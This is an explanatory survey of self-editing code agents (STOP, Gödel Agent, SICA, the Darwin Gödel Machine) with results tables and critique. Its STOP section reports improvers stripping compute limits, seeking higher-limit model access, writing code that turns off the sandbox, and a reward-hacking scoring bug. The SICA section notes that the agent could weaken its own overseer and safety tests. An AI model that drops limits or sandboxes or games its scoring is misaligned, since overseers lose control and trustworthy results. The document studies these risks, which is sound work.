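With GPT-4, the seed improver scored about 61% on 50 fresh puzzles. The average score over five independent runs rose with each of the first three rounds of self-improvement. The score in a single run can still fall from one round to the next, partly by chance and partly because an improver that is better at improving parity programs may be worse at rewriting improvers.

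Zelikman and colleagues also ran two simpler methods ten times each. The first asked GPT-4 for one improved program, with no scoring. The programs that worked averaged 57.7%, and the average fell to 49.6% when programs that crashed were included. The second, a greedy improver that repeatedly requests as many candidates as allowed and continues from the best, reached 64.2%. That loop takes only a few minutes to write and beats the seed improver by three points, so the seed was easy to improve.

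Weaker models made the improver worse. In 25 runs with GPT-3.5, performance fell on average, and only three runs (12%) gained at least 3%. GPT-3.5 had started ahead of GPT-4, at 65%, because GPT-4 wrote more ambitious programs that ran out of time, such as one that trained a neural network for a thousand epochs.

GPT-3.5's ideas were generally reasonable, but its code was often too crude or wrong. In some runs it proposed replacing random bits of text in a few lines of the program. This might not harm a short parity program, but it damages the longer improver. In other runs, nearly every candidate made things worse, so the highest-scoring one was an improver that accidentally returned its input unchanged, which prevented any further improvement. With Mixtral, an open model the researchers added later, performance declined more slowly because most of its changes were small and harmless, such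 as better documentation.

PAL and Live-SWE-agent also made the weakest models perform worse, but only on the task at hand. In STOP, the harm can carry into later rounds because each improver writes the next one.

### The strategies GPT-4 proposed

The most common strategy was beam search, which keeps a short list of the best programs so far and tries to improve each of them. GPT-4 also generated many genetic algorithms, which combine pairs of programs and make random changes to the results. Most of these changed individual characters or joined two programs at an arbitrary line, which almost always breaks the code. The better ones used the language model to combine the programs. Other improvers worked on one function at a time, so that a failure in one part didn't discard a good version of another.

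In simulated annealing, the improver sometimes accepts a program that scores worse than the current one, but less often as the search goes on. This can get it out of a dead end where every small change lowers the score. Some improvers started with the model's temperature high, which makes its replies more random, and lowered it as the budget ran out.

GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021, before researchers had published most scaffolds of this kind, so it probably did not copy beam search for language models from Tree of Thoughts, a similar scaffold from 2023. Beam search itself is much older, and Zelikman and colleagues accept that GPT-4 didn't invent the underlying methods. They consider the new part to be the automatic search for ways to apply those methods to language models.

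An improver's code doesn't always carry out its intended strategy. One improver from the tenth round, which Zelikman and colleagues print in full, keeps the three best programs and shifts between cautious and adventurous requests depending on which have recently worked. But it builds its prompt only once, from the original program, so it always asks the model to improve that program rather than the better ones it has kept. The list of three affects only how many replies it requests. The improver does fix the flaw in I₀'s selection rule, because it returns the original program if nothing beats it.

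New ideas also became rarer. Later rounds mostly refined the existing method, for example by storing scores to avoid recomputing them, although the ten-round improver only began dividing its requests into cautious and adventurous ones in round seven.

### Transfer to other tasks

The researchers tested whether self-improvement had produced only a trick for parity puzzles. They took one of the better improvers after four rounds on the noisy parity task and applied it unchanged to five other tasks.

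| Task | Starting program | With the seed improver | With the improved improver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3SAT | 0% | 21.2% | 75.1% |
| Parity without noise | 50.0% | 59.3% | 81.7% |
| Maxcut | 0% | 58.7% | 74.2% |
| String grid distance | 43.9% | 44.3% | 56.7% |
| Modified quadratic assignment | 20.4% | 20.6% | 22.1% |

In 3SAT, a program must find true-or-false values for 50 variables that satisfy 200 short conditions, within a hundredth of a second. In Maxcut, it must divide the points of a network into two groups so that the links between the groups have the largest possible total weight. String grid distance comes from a programming competition. In quadratic assignment, the program must place facilities so that the traffic between them travels a short total distance.

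The improved improver scored higher on all five tasks, by 1.5 to 53.9 points. This is the paper's best evidence that self-improvement produced something generally useful, but it comes from a single improver that the researchers picked for its good results. That improver was still far from perfect on parity without noise, a task that Gaussian elimination, a standard method, solves easily.

Some of the gain may come from extra attempts. Both improvers had the same limits, but the seed improver requests one batch of programs and stops, while the improved one requests three, at temperatures of 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0, and returns the best program from all of them. Its code also recalculates the temperatures from the scores, but this doesn't affect the requests because the loop has already fixed its three values. A fairer comparison would let the seed improver send its prompt three times. The same doubt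 applies to more recent systems. *Dalek* (2026) cites a finding that, with equal budgets, automatic changes to a scaffold do not consistently beat using more computation on each answer.

### Lost limits, dropped sandboxes and a scoring bug

The researchers limited how often an improver could call the model and the score function. When they did not strictly enforce these limits, most early programs still stayed within them. But the programs that exceeded them scored higher, so the improver selected those, and exceeding the limits became normal even though no program had been written for that purpose.

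The model also tended to remove limits written into the seed improver when revising it, with "simplification" as the stated reason. At least one program tried to create a new connection to the model with higher limits than the one it had received. In response, the researchers moved the limits from the improver's prompt to the description of the score function, which the improver doesn't edit.

The researchers also measured how often models wrote code that would run outside a sandbox, whose on/off setting appeared in the improver's own code. They had each model write 10,000 independent improvements of the seed and searched the text for signs of such code. GPT-4 produced it in 0.42% of cases and GPT-3.5 in 0.12%. Adding a comment that warned the model not to change the setting didn't lower these rates. They were 0.46% and 0.17% with the warning, and the small increases may be due to chance.

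The usual stated reason was efficiency. One of GPT-4's proposals was to save computation by ranking all the candidates outside the sandbox and then running only the best few inside it, but any harmful program would already have run during the ranking. The researchers found no mention of malice in the models' plans, and they note that it is unclear what "intent" would mean for a model.

These percentages measure how often the generated code contained suspicious text, not how often it escaped the sandbox. Nobody ran the programs, and some might never have reached the line in question. But a self-improvement loop generates many programs. At GPT-4's rate, a round with 25 candidates has about a 10% chance of including at least one that drops the sandbox, and four such rounds have about a 34% chance. If that candidate actually runs faster, it may also score higher. An outer program that the improver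 cannot edit could enforce the sandbox regardless of what the new code contains.

The scoring code also had a fault that could push accuracy above 100%. It counted how many of a program's predictions matched the correct labels and divided by the number of labels. This works if both are plain lists, but if one is a column and the other a row, the numerical library it used compares every prediction with every label instead of reporting an error. For 20 strings, that makes 400 comparisons, and if half of them match by chance, the accuracy comes out as 200/20, or 1000%. One version of the improver led to predictions in an unexpected shape, and the reported accuracy was over 1000%.

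The score above 100% is a case of reward hacking, though it looks more like an accident than an attempt to cheat. The improver would have kept the faulty program either way, because no correct program could score higher. The researchers could spot the problem because such a score is impossible, but a bug that raised a score from 61% to 75% would have looked like progress.

### Recursion with a fixed model

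STOP never changes the language model. GPT-4 has the same weights after ten rounds as before, so the improver can only find better ways of using it. This is an obvious objection to calling STOP recursive self-improvement, and Zelikman and colleagues largely agree with it. They write that STOP is "not full recursive self-improvement" and use the narrower term "recursively self-improving code generation". They also cite the fixed model as a reason to think the work is fairly safe, along with their belief that STOP's scaffolds were no better than those that experts build by hand.

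The researchers argue that scaffolds still matter, because tests with a plain prompt will underestimate a model that can write code to improve its own results. They add that companies were beginning to let customers fine-tune closed models, so a later system could also change the model's weights. They would rather discover problems like the dropped sandbox with GPT-4 in a simple setting than with a stronger model in real use.

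Keeping the model fixed may even speed up self-improvement. A commenter on the LessWrong post *forecasting future gains due to post training enhancements* gives STOP as an example of self-modification that doesn't require waiting for a new large model to be trained.

STOP could still count as recursive self-improvement even though the model's weights are fixed, because the part that makes the improvements could get better without any change to the weights. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) calls self-improvement recursive when it extends to the mechanism that produces later improvements. STOP edits that mechanism, but a higher score on parity puzzles is only indirect evidence that an improver has become better at producing improvers.

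Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, describe a more direct test, which gives an earlier and a later improver the same starting program and budget and compares what they produce. Of 26 studies that described their systems as recursively self-improving and claimed a better improver, only four had run this test, including STOP. The result for STOP was "mixed", which fits the gains with GPT-4 and the losses with weaker models.

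Even this test used parity programs as the starting point. To find out whether STOP's gains build on each other, one would have to give I₀ and I₃ the same improver to rewrite and compare the successors they produce. Zelikman and colleagues define a score that would reward skill at producing better improvers, based on repeated coin flips. On heads, the score is the improver's result on ordinary tasks. On tails, the improver produces a new improver, and the coin is flipped again for that one. With a fair coin, half the weight goes to the improver's own results, a quarter to its successor's, an eighth to the next one's, and so on. The experiments used the simpler û, which takes much less computation.

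STOP showed that GPT-4 could write a better improver than the one it started with, at least for a few small programming tasks. It did not show that each improver was better than the last at making further improvements, and later rounds produced fewer new ideas, which suggests that the process was slowing down.

The models all date from 2023, so the gains and the 0.42% may not hold for the much stronger models of 2026. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026), which cites STOP, ran the direct test on a newer system. It made two copies of the system and improved one with the original improver and the other with an updated improver. Chen and colleagues report that, with equal budgets, the original improver added 4.9 points and the updated one added 7.2.

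STOP keeps only one improver at a time, so a bad round can permanently replace a good version. The researchers suggested keeping a population instead. *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N* (2026) describes STOP as part of the motivation for the Darwin Gödel Machine, which keeps such a population in an archive and requires each agent to be able to modify itself. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) returned to an editable improver in *Hyperagents* and tried it on tasks outside programming.

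## Gödel Agent and SICA, single agents that edit their own code

STOP rewrote one short program, the improver, and tested it on small puzzles. Gödel Agent and the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA) can edit a whole agent, including the part that solves tasks and the part that makes the edits. Gödel Agent replaces functions in its own memory as it runs. SICA edits its code files, and the new version starts in the next round. Both papers compare their designs with an earlier system, Meta Agent Search, whose editor could not change itself.

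### Meta Agent Search

Hu, Lu and Clune (2024), in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, used a language model to invent agents. Their meta agent, the part that modifies agents, is GPT-4 with a fixed set of prompts. It designs each new agent by writing a Python function called `forward`, which takes a question and returns an answer. A framework of under 100 lines provides basic functions, such as sending a prompt to a model.

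The search starts from an archive of well-known hand-designed agents. The meta agent reads the archive, describes a new idea, writes the code and reviews it twice to check that the idea is new. The system then runs the new agent on a set of validation questions. If the code crashes, the meta agent can try to fix it up to five times. The system adds the new agent and its score to the archive, and the cycle repeats 30 times.

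The resulting agents did well even on tasks they were not designed for. One agent, which the search found using multilingual maths problems, scored 69.5% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, while the best hand-designed agent scored 43.6% with the same model, GPT-3.5. But the search did not change the meta agent itself, which worked the same way in the thirtieth round as in the first, except that it had more examples to read. Hu and colleagues listed improving the meta agent as future work.

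### Gödel Agent and monkey patching

Two months later, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Gödel Agent*, made the editor editable. They describe the difference with two formulas. In a system like Meta Agent Search, a fixed procedure I turns one task-solving program π into the next, using the score r:

πₜ₊₁ = I(πₜ, rₜ)

Gödel Agent's procedure also produces its own successor, guided by a goal g written in ordinary language:

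(πₜ₊₁, Iₜ₊₁) = Iₜ(πₜ, Iₜ, rₜ, g)

The name comes from Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, but Gödel Agent relies on test scores, not proofs.

At each step, the model receives the agent's code, the latest score and the goal, and returns a list of actions. There are four basic ones:

- `self_inspect` reads the agent's current code from memory.
- `interact` runs the current solver on validation questions and returns the score.
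- `self_update` replaces part of the code with new code from the model.
- `continue_improve` calls the whole procedure again.

The update uses monkey patching, which means replacing part of a program in memory while the program runs. Python makes this easy because a function's name is only a label that the program can attach to different code. An illustrative patch might look like this, where `ask_model` sends the question to a language model:

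```python
import agent_module

def new_solver(agent, task):
    answers = [ask_model(task) for _ in range(5)]
    return max(set(answers), key=answers.count)

agent_module.solver = new_solver
```

The new solver queries the model five times instead of once and returns the most common answer. The last line replaces the old solver in memory, so any code that later calls `agent_module.solver` gets the new version. The file on disk still contains the old version, so the change is lost when the process ends unless something saves it.

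A patch doesn't affect a call that is already in progress. If the agent's main routine were one long loop, the agent would keep running the old version after the model had replaced it. Yin and colleagues therefore wrote the main routine as a function that calls itself. Each new call looks up the current code, so an edit to the improvement procedure takes effect at the next step.

Gödel Agent's design only partly removes human assumptions about how an agent should work, although the paper says it removes them. The goal prompt suggests techniques to try, including having several models debate and assigning them different roles. Both are among the hand-designed methods that Gödel Agent was compared with.

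### Gödel Agent's scores, costs and crashes

Yin and colleagues tested Gödel Agent on the same four benchmarks that Hu and colleagues used: DROP (reading comprehension), MGSM (school maths problems in several languages), MMLU (questions on many academic subjects) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions). GPT-4o made the edits and GPT-3.5 answered the questions. Gödel Agent started each time with a simple chain-of-thought solver and had up to 30 steps to improve it.

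| Agent | DROP | MGSM | MMLU | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 64.2 | 28.0 | 65.4 | 29.2 |
| Best hand-designed agent on each task | 65.8 | 39.0 | 65.9 | 31.6 |
| Meta Agent Search | 79.4 | 53.4 | 69.6 | 34.6 |
| Gödel Agent, answering with GPT-3.5 | 80.9 | 64.2 | 70.9 | 34.9 |
| Gödel Agent, unrestricted | 90.5 | 90.6 | 87.9 | 55.7 |

Gödel Agent is clearly ahead of Meta Agent Search only on MGSM. The other gaps are 1.5 points or less, within the margins of error. The unrestricted scores are much higher mainly because the agent started sending some questions to stronger models such as GPT-4o. Nobody had told it to do this, though the goal prompt encouraged it to seek outside help. Using stronger models is a sensible way to get more answers right, but the higher scores are little evidence that the agent's design had improved.

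The MGSM result is also less impressive than it looks. The best solver that Yin and colleagues print for this task asks GPT-3.5 for five step-by-step answers, tells it to verify each step and give a whole number, and takes the most common answer. This is close to self-consistency, a hand-designed method that scored 28.2% in Hu and colleagues' tests. In one of the agent's printed analyses, a solver that made a single call and required a whole number already scored 45% on the validation questions. Yin and colleagues took the hand-designed agents' scores from Hu and colleagues' paper, so some of the gap may come from small differences in prompts and answer formats.

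A full Gödel Agent run of 30 self-improvement steps cost about $15, compared with $300 for Meta Agent Search. Yin and colleagues attribute the saving to continuous feedback, which lets the agent change its approach quickly. Most of the $15 paid for the model to repeatedly reprocess the agent's history, which grows with every step.

Gödel Agent sometimes found a much better approach. In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. For 4, 7, 8 and 8, one answer is (7 − 8 ÷ 8) × 4. Gödel Agent began by asking a language model for the answer. After six failed attempts to improve this method, it replaced the language model with a program that tries the possible combinations, and accuracy rose to 100%. In other runs, it kept the language model and added code to check the answers, which raised accuracy by more than ten percentage points.

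It also made some very bad edits. Its sixth MGSM solver, for example, didn't use a language model. It picked out the numbers in a problem, added them if the text contained "sum" or "total", subtracted if it contained "difference" or "less", and so on. A problem with none of these English keywords, such as one in Japanese, got the answer 0.

Yin and colleagues ran the process 100 times on MGSM to see how often such edits did lasting harm. Performance dropped temporarily in 92% of the runs. The final solver was worse than the first in 14%, and 4% ended in a crash. The crashes typically happened when the agent had broken the code it used to improve itself and could no longer repair it.

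The scaffold catches errors and shows the model the error message at the next step, so most errors did not end a run. Removing this error handling lowered the MGSM score from 64.2% to 49.4%, the largest drop from removing any of the four extra tools the agent started with. Removing the tool that lets the model reason before it acts lowered the score almost as much.

In the Game of 24 experiments, the agent also edited its improvement procedure, adding more detailed error reports and a way to try several changes in parallel. It is hard to tell whether this helped. Meta Agent Search has a fixed improvement procedure, but it also differs from Gödel Agent in other ways, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the benefit of being able to change the procedure.

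### SICA's loop and utility formula

Gödel Agent had special tools for adjusting its own functions and worked on question-answering tasks. SICA is a general coding agent that edits its own source code as it would any other code. Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, started with an agent that could open, close and overwrite files and run shell commands. It could also delegate work to sub-agents, which are separate model calls with their own instructions and context. Most sub-agents ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with OpenAI's o3-mini for difficult reasoning.

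In each round, the loop tests the newest version on a set of benchmarks, saves the results in an archive and selects the version with the highest utility so far. That version looks through the archive for problems, chooses one improvement and writes it into a copy of its own code, which becomes the next version. If version 9 is the best so far and version 10 is worse, version 9 makes the next edit too, again starting from a copy of its own code.

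The utility formula combines the benchmark score with cost and time:

U = 0.5 × score + 0.25 × (1 − cost/$10) + 0.25 × (1 − time/300 s)

The score runs from 0 to 1. The formula caps cost at $10 and time at 300 seconds, so neither bracket can go below zero. If an agent reaches the 300-second limit, the scaffold stops it and halves its utility.

For example, solving a problem for $2 in two minutes scores 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.15 = 0.85. The formula weights speed and cost heavily. An agent that gave up immediately at no cost would score 0.5, about the same score as one that solved the problem for $10 just before the time limit. An agent that gave a wrong answer after 30 seconds and 50 cents would score 0.46, higher than the 0.31 for one that found the right answer but had spent $5 and was still running at the limit.

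SICA's benchmark scores mostly rose, so this doesn't mean it learned to give up. But the "best version" is the one that scores highest on this formula, whose weights Robeyns and colleagues chose.

### From 17% to 53%

The main experiment ran for 15 rounds and cost about $7,000. SICA's score on 50 problems from SWE-bench Verified rose from 17% to 53% by round 14, then fell to 51% in round 15. The table shows some of the versions.

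| Version | Edit that produced it | Score on the 50 problems |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None (starting agent) | 17% |
| 1 | A tool that chooses how to edit a file | 14% |
| 3 | Edits that replace only the changed part of a file | 22% |
| 4 | Simpler tests for one of the editing tools | 38% |
| 8 | Shorter reports after each edit | 27% |
| 9 | A tool that finds where the code defines a name | 47% |
| 13 | Shorter summaries of changes, adapted to the file type | 27% |
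| 14 | A faster version of the name-finding tool | 53% |

The starting agent could change a file only by rewriting the whole file, which was slow and used many tokens. Several early edits to its own code fixed this. The tool in version 9 parses Python code into a tree to find where a function or variable is defined, so the agent no longer has to search the text for the right occurrence.

These two changes make sense as improvements, but the score jumps after single edits are unreliable. With only 50 problems, chance can easily move a score near 50% by seven points in either direction. One of the largest gains, from 22% to 38%, came with an edit that only tidied up some tests. The rise over the whole run is too large to put down to chance, but we can't tell from the table how much each edit contributed.

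The time limit also made the starting score unusually low. Robeyns and colleagues note that five minutes is short for a SWE-bench problem and that much of the early gain came from faster, cheaper file editing. An agent that needed eight minutes to solve a problem counts as improved once it needs only four, which is useful but doesn't show that it can solve problems it couldn't have solved before with more time.

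The 53% score was also no better than what people could build by hand. According to *The End of Code Review* (2026), the best systems had already passed 50% on SWE-bench Verified by late 2024. Scores have since risen well above that. In *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026), a more recent self-editing system, the starting agent solved 68.3% of a 60-problem subset before making any edits.

SICA gained less on other tasks. On LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, its score rose from 65% to 71%, after falling as low as 54%. In a separate experiment on AIME, a mathematics competition, and a difficult part of GPQA, it barely improved. It averaged about 76% across the two, below what o3-mini scored alone at its highest reasoning setting, which was 87% on AIME and 79% on GPQA.

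In many of these runs, the main agent just passed the question to the o3-mini sub-agent. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that the extra reasoning steps SICA added to its scaffold may have interrupted a model already trained to reason on its own. Unlike a new file-editing tool, which gives the model an ability it lacked, instructions on how to think may only interfere with its reasoning.

### SICA's overseer

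SICA can take about an hour to make one edit, long enough for it to get stuck without anyone noticing. Robeyns and colleagues therefore gave it an overseer, a language-model process that runs alongside the agent. Every 30 seconds by default, and after important events, the overseer receives a summary of which sub-agents are running, what they have written and which tools they have used.

The overseer can send a message to a running agent or to the agent that started it. In serious cases it can cancel an agent, but its instructions require at least one warning first. In an example from the paper, a sub-agent kept trying to install a program without making progress and ignored a warning. The overseer cancelled it and advised the agent in charge to start another with clearer instructions.

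If SICA changes a tool and then tries it out directly, it will be using the old version, because the running process loaded its code before the edit. A rule specific to self-editing therefore requires the overseer to step in at once and tell SICA to start a fresh copy of the agent or write a test script.

The overseer is mainly meant to catch loops, wasted effort and departures from the task. It does not approve edits before they go into use, and it would have little reason to stop a harmful edit made efficiently. Robeyns and colleagues say that its prompt could list other grounds for cancelling an agent and that it could run on a different model. But the overseer is part of the code that SICA can edit, so a later version could weaken it.

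People can follow the same events in a web interface. Robeyns and colleagues consider this strong protection while the model's weights stay fixed, but "clearly inadequate" for a system that also changes its weights. They also suggest adding safety tests to the benchmarks, so that each version must pass them before becoming the editor. SICA might also be able to weaken these tests, since two of its existing benchmarks are defined in its own codebase.

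### Editing in memory or on disk

A monkey patch takes effect the next time the program calls the function, with no restart. If the bookkeeping pipeline worked this way, it could correct `invoice_total` halfway through a batch and use the new version on the next invoice. SICA instead has to write the change, test it and run the new version through the benchmarks. One edit that the paper follows in detail took about ten minutes, and the benchmark run that follows costs more than the edit. The $7,000 and $15 totals aren't directly comparable, because repairing real software takes far more model calls than answering exam questions.

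SICA's slower method makes recovery easier. While it works on version 10, the running editor and the saved copy of version 9 remain intact. If version 10 doesn't start, the round wastes time and money, but SICA can continue from version 9. Gödel Agent edits the only copy that is running. Its prompt includes an instruction to return to an earlier state if an error persists, but it can do so only if it still has the earlier code and the code that restores it still runs.

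A fixed outer program could restart Gödel Agent after a crash, but the agent couldn't change that program. A more recent system, described in *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (Zhou, 2026), has a similar limit. It lets a model rewrite both an agent and the strategy for editing it, but loads the outermost editing code from a template that the model can't change.

Edits on disk are also easier for a person to check. SICA keeps a separate copy of its code for every version, with a description and a log of changes. The agent writes the log itself, so an entry may describe what an edit was supposed to do rather than what it did, but a reader can compare the files directly. Gödel Agent's original file contains only the code from before the first patch, so the scaffold has to save each change separately, and the saved code may be unclear. By its twentieth step on MGSM, one run had produced a solver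 with a meaningless comment about a "rabbit-proof syntax tactline".

### The trouble with a single line of descent

Both agents develop along essentially a single line. Gödel Agent always edits the code in memory. SICA keeps its old versions but builds only on the one with the highest utility so far. As in STOP, a bad edit can therefore affect later ones, especially if it damages a tool the agent uses for editing.

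Suppose SICA changes its file viewer to show only the first 200 lines of each file. This saves time and money, and by luck the new version also solves two more of the 50 problems than the last. It becomes the best version so far and therefore the next editor. From then on, the agent reads its own source code through a viewer that hides the end of every long file, and its later edits may break code it can't see. SICA's selection rule guards against edits that clearly lower the utility, but it doesn't catch this one because the measured utility rose.

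The rule can also reject a good idea too early. A new tool may lower the score at first because it has a bug or because the prompt doesn't yet explain it. SICA then returns to the older version with the higher utility, so it will probably never make the next edit, even if that edit would have fixed the problem.

Robeyns and colleagues found that SICA's first suggestions strongly influenced later ones, which were often variations on the same theme. A run that started with a poor idea, such as an elaborate way to store open files, tended to keep producing poor ones. Gödel Agent's starting method also mattered. In tests on the Game of 24, runs that began with a weak method improved more but did not overtake those that began with Tree of Thoughts.

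Zhang and colleagues later measured how the choice of which version to edit affects scores on SWE-bench Verified, using a coding agent that started at 20%. When each edit built on the latest working version, the best score was 23%. When each edit built on the best version so far, as in SICA, the best score was 39.7%. Their own system, the Darwin Gödel Machine, keeps an archive in which any working version can be the starting point for a new one, and it reached 50%.

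## The Darwin Gödel Machine, a growing archive of self-edited agents

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) is a coding agent that edits its own source code, as SICA does, but it can start a new branch from almost any earlier version. Zhang and colleagues published it in 2025. Its name refers to Schmidhuber's *Goedel Machines* and to evolution. The DGM makes many variants of an agent, tests them, and usually gives the better ones more descendants, rather than searching for proofs as a Gödel machine does.

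### One round of the search

The archive begins with a single, deliberately simple agent. It has one tool for running shell commands and another for viewing, creating and overwriting files, which can only handle a file as a whole. Claude 3.5 Sonnet decides when to use them, and its weights never change. In simplified form, the search looks like this:

```python
archive = [first_agent]
for step in range(80):
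    parent = choose_parent(archive)
    request = diagnose(parent.code, parent.failed_attempt)
    child = parent.edit(copy(parent.code), request)
    child.score = test(child)
    if child.can_edit_code:
        archive.append(child)
```

After choosing a parent, the DGM takes a task that the parent failed and looks for the cause. In the experiments, a separate model, OpenAI's o1, did this analysis because Zhang and colleagues judged it better at reasoning, although they describe the step as the parent analysing its own logs. o1 receives the parent's source code, the log of the failed attempt, the parent's proposed fix, and the hidden tests with their results. It then lists possible improvements and picks one, which must be useful for any project, not just the failed task.

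o1 writes its choice up as an issue, the same kind of request that makes up SWE-bench. The parent gets this issue along with a copy of its own code, so changing itself is one more programming job. The edited copy is the child.

Because o1 sees the hidden tests, its suggestions could leak answers into the child's code. Zhang and colleagues read the logs and edits by hand and found no sign of this.

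The child then attempts ten benchmark tasks, mainly to check that it works. The DGM discards a child that doesn't run or can no longer edit code. Any other child enters the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent. The DGM uses the score later, when it chooses the next parent.

### Choosing a parent

Each agent in the archive has a weight that depends on α, the fraction of tasks it solved, and n, the number of its children that can still edit code:

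w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

The chance of choosing an agent is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. The first factor in the weight grows with the agent's score, most steeply around 50%. The second shrinks with every working child the agent has, which steers the search towards less-explored agents.

Suppose the archive holds two agents. Agent A solves 50% of its tasks and has four working children, while agent B solves 30% and has none.

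- A's weight is 0.5 × 1/5 = 0.100.
- B's weight is 0.119 × 1 = 0.119.

The weights add up to 0.219, so A has a 46% chance of becoming the next parent and B has a 54% chance. If A, like B, had no children, its weight would be 0.5 and its chance 81%. A high-scoring agent is therefore more likely to be chosen at first, but weaker agents' chances rise as it gains children. The rule excludes agents with a perfect score, since they can't improve on it, but every other agent always has some chance of being chosen.

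### The parts that stay fixed

The agents can rewrite their own tools, prompts and control code, but not the selection formula, the rule for entering the archive, the instructions for o1 or the tests. Zhang and colleagues kept the search procedure fixed to save computation. To judge a change to it, they would have to run whole searches and compare the results, and a single search already took about two weeks.

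The diagnosis step may hold the system back more. Zhang and colleagues' *Hyperagents*, a later paper with some of the same authors, calls it a bottleneck because even a much improved agent still gets its suggestions from the same handwritten procedure.

Every agent runs in a sandbox with a time limit and restricted access to the network.

### Results on SWE-bench Verified and Polyglot

The main run produced 80 children, two at a time, and cost about $22,000. Testing all of them on the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified would have cost far more, so Zhang and colleagues tested them in stages. A child that passed the first ten tasks attempted 50 more. If it solved over 40% of those 60 and ranked among the archive's top two, it attempted a set of 200 tasks.

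The first agent solved 20.0% of the 200 tasks and the best one 50.0%. OpenHands with CodeAct, a human-designed agent, solved 51.0% of the same tasks with the same model. In April 2025, OpenHands was the best open-source agent whose results the SWE-bench team had reproduced. So the DGM roughly matched the public human-designed agents available then, but not the best commercial ones.

These scores are out of date, because newer models do much better with simple scaffolds. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (*Huxley-Gödel Machine*, 2026) reran the DGM on the 60-task set, with GPT-5 making the edits and GPT-5 mini solving the tasks. The first agent already solved 40.0% of the tasks before any editing, and the best later agent solved 53.3%.

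The 200 tasks are also a narrow sample. According to the paper's list, 153 come from Django, a framework for building websites, 25 from the documentation tool Sphinx, and 22 from the astronomy library Astropy. None come from the other nine projects in the benchmark.

On Polyglot, the set of exercises in six programming languages, Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the edits and the cheaper o3-mini solved the tasks. The score on 50 exercises rose from 14.0% to 38.0%. When Zhang and colleagues then tested the first and best agents on the full benchmark, the first scored 14.2% and the best scored 30.7%. The best agent still did better than Aider, a popular human-designed agent whose developer compiled the benchmark.

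The fall from 38.0% to 30.7% is to be expected after picking the highest of many noisy scores, because the highest score usually reflects luck as well as ability. Chen and colleagues calculate how large this effect can be. If 99 new versions are all exactly as good as the original, the highest score will still beat the original's by about 2.5 standard deviations on average. On 50 tasks with a success rate of 14%, that is about 12 percentage points. The DGM made fewer versions and gave them all the same tasks, so luck probably added less. The 30-point rise on SWE-bench Verified is too large for luck alone to explain, but luck may account for some of it.

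### The edits behind the gains

A programmer might have added many of the best agent's improvements in an afternoon. One early edit let the agent view a range of lines instead of a whole file. Agent 24, the ancestor of a large part of the archive, gained a command that replaces one piece of text with another and makes no change if the original text appears more than once. SICA's early gains also came from replacing whole-file edits.

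Other edits changed how the agent works. One added a check that runs before the agent submits a repair. If the repair is empty or changes only test files, the agent starts again from the original code, up to a total of three attempts. The first version of this check identifies test files by how their paths begin or end. It catches `tests/test_forms.py` but would accept `astropy/table/tests/test_table.py` as source code. The first 60 tasks probably would not have exposed this flaw, because they come only from Django and Sphinx, which keep their tests in a top-level `tests` folder.

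Later agents make several attempts at a task and use another model call to pick the best one. This takes more computation per answer, and Zhang and colleagues confirm that better agents generally cost more to run, though some expensive agents did worse than cheaper ones. The rise from 20% to 50% therefore reflects both better tools and more attempts per task.

### The archive and self-editing, removed one at a time

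Zhang and colleagues ran weakened versions of the DGM to find out which parts mattered. In one, the first agent made every edit, so the archive grew but the editor never improved. In another, agents edited themselves but the system kept only the latest working version. A third, like Robeyns and colleagues' SICA, always built on the best agent so far. The last column gives the share of children on SWE-bench Verified that could still edit code.

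| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot | Working children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% | 51.3% |
| First agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% | 32.5% |
| Only the latest working agent kept | 23.0% | 14.0% | 32.5% |
| Best agent so far is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% | not reported |

Without the archive, the DGM made no progress on Polyglot and little on SWE-bench Verified, because later edits built on each bad one. With a fixed editor, the scores rose early and then levelled off.

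The compared runs made the same number of edits but did not cost the same. The full run cost about $22,000, while the two other versions with cost estimates, one with a fixed editor and one without an archive, cost about $10,000 each. Much of the gap probably comes from testing, because 41 of the 80 children worked in the full run and only 26 of 80 in each of the other two. At the paper's estimate of $350 to test an agent on 60 tasks, testing the working agents would cost roughly $14,000 in the full run and $9,000 in each of the others. The full run also had 15 more working agents from which to pick the best.

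Each SWE-bench figure comes from a single run. Zhang and colleagues repeated the full Polyglot run, and three runs averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap of eight points or more on Polyglot, although they report no repeats for the weakened versions.

The lineage of the best SWE-bench agent shows how the archive helps. Two of its ancestors, created at iterations 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents. The DGM kept both and later built on them, producing agents that beat all earlier ones. A system that built only on its best agent would have abandoned both branches.

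Zhang and colleagues see the agents at these dips as stepping stones, with a useful feature that had not yet raised their scores. But with so few test tasks, an agent as good as its parent could also score several points lower by chance. The archive helps in this case too, because one unlucky test doesn't end a branch.

### Transfer to other models, benchmarks and languages

Edits that suited only Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have lost their value with the next model, so Zhang and colleagues ran the first agent and the best one with other models, without editing either agent further.

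| Benchmark | Model | First agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (200 tasks) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified (200 tasks) | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Polyglot (full) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot (full) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

The gain on SWE-bench Verified is larger with Claude 3.7 Sonnet than with the model the DGM used during its search. Oddly, the newer Claude scored only 19.0% in the first agent, slightly below the older one. The first agent's crude tools probably held both models back, so the stronger model had a lot to gain from better ones.

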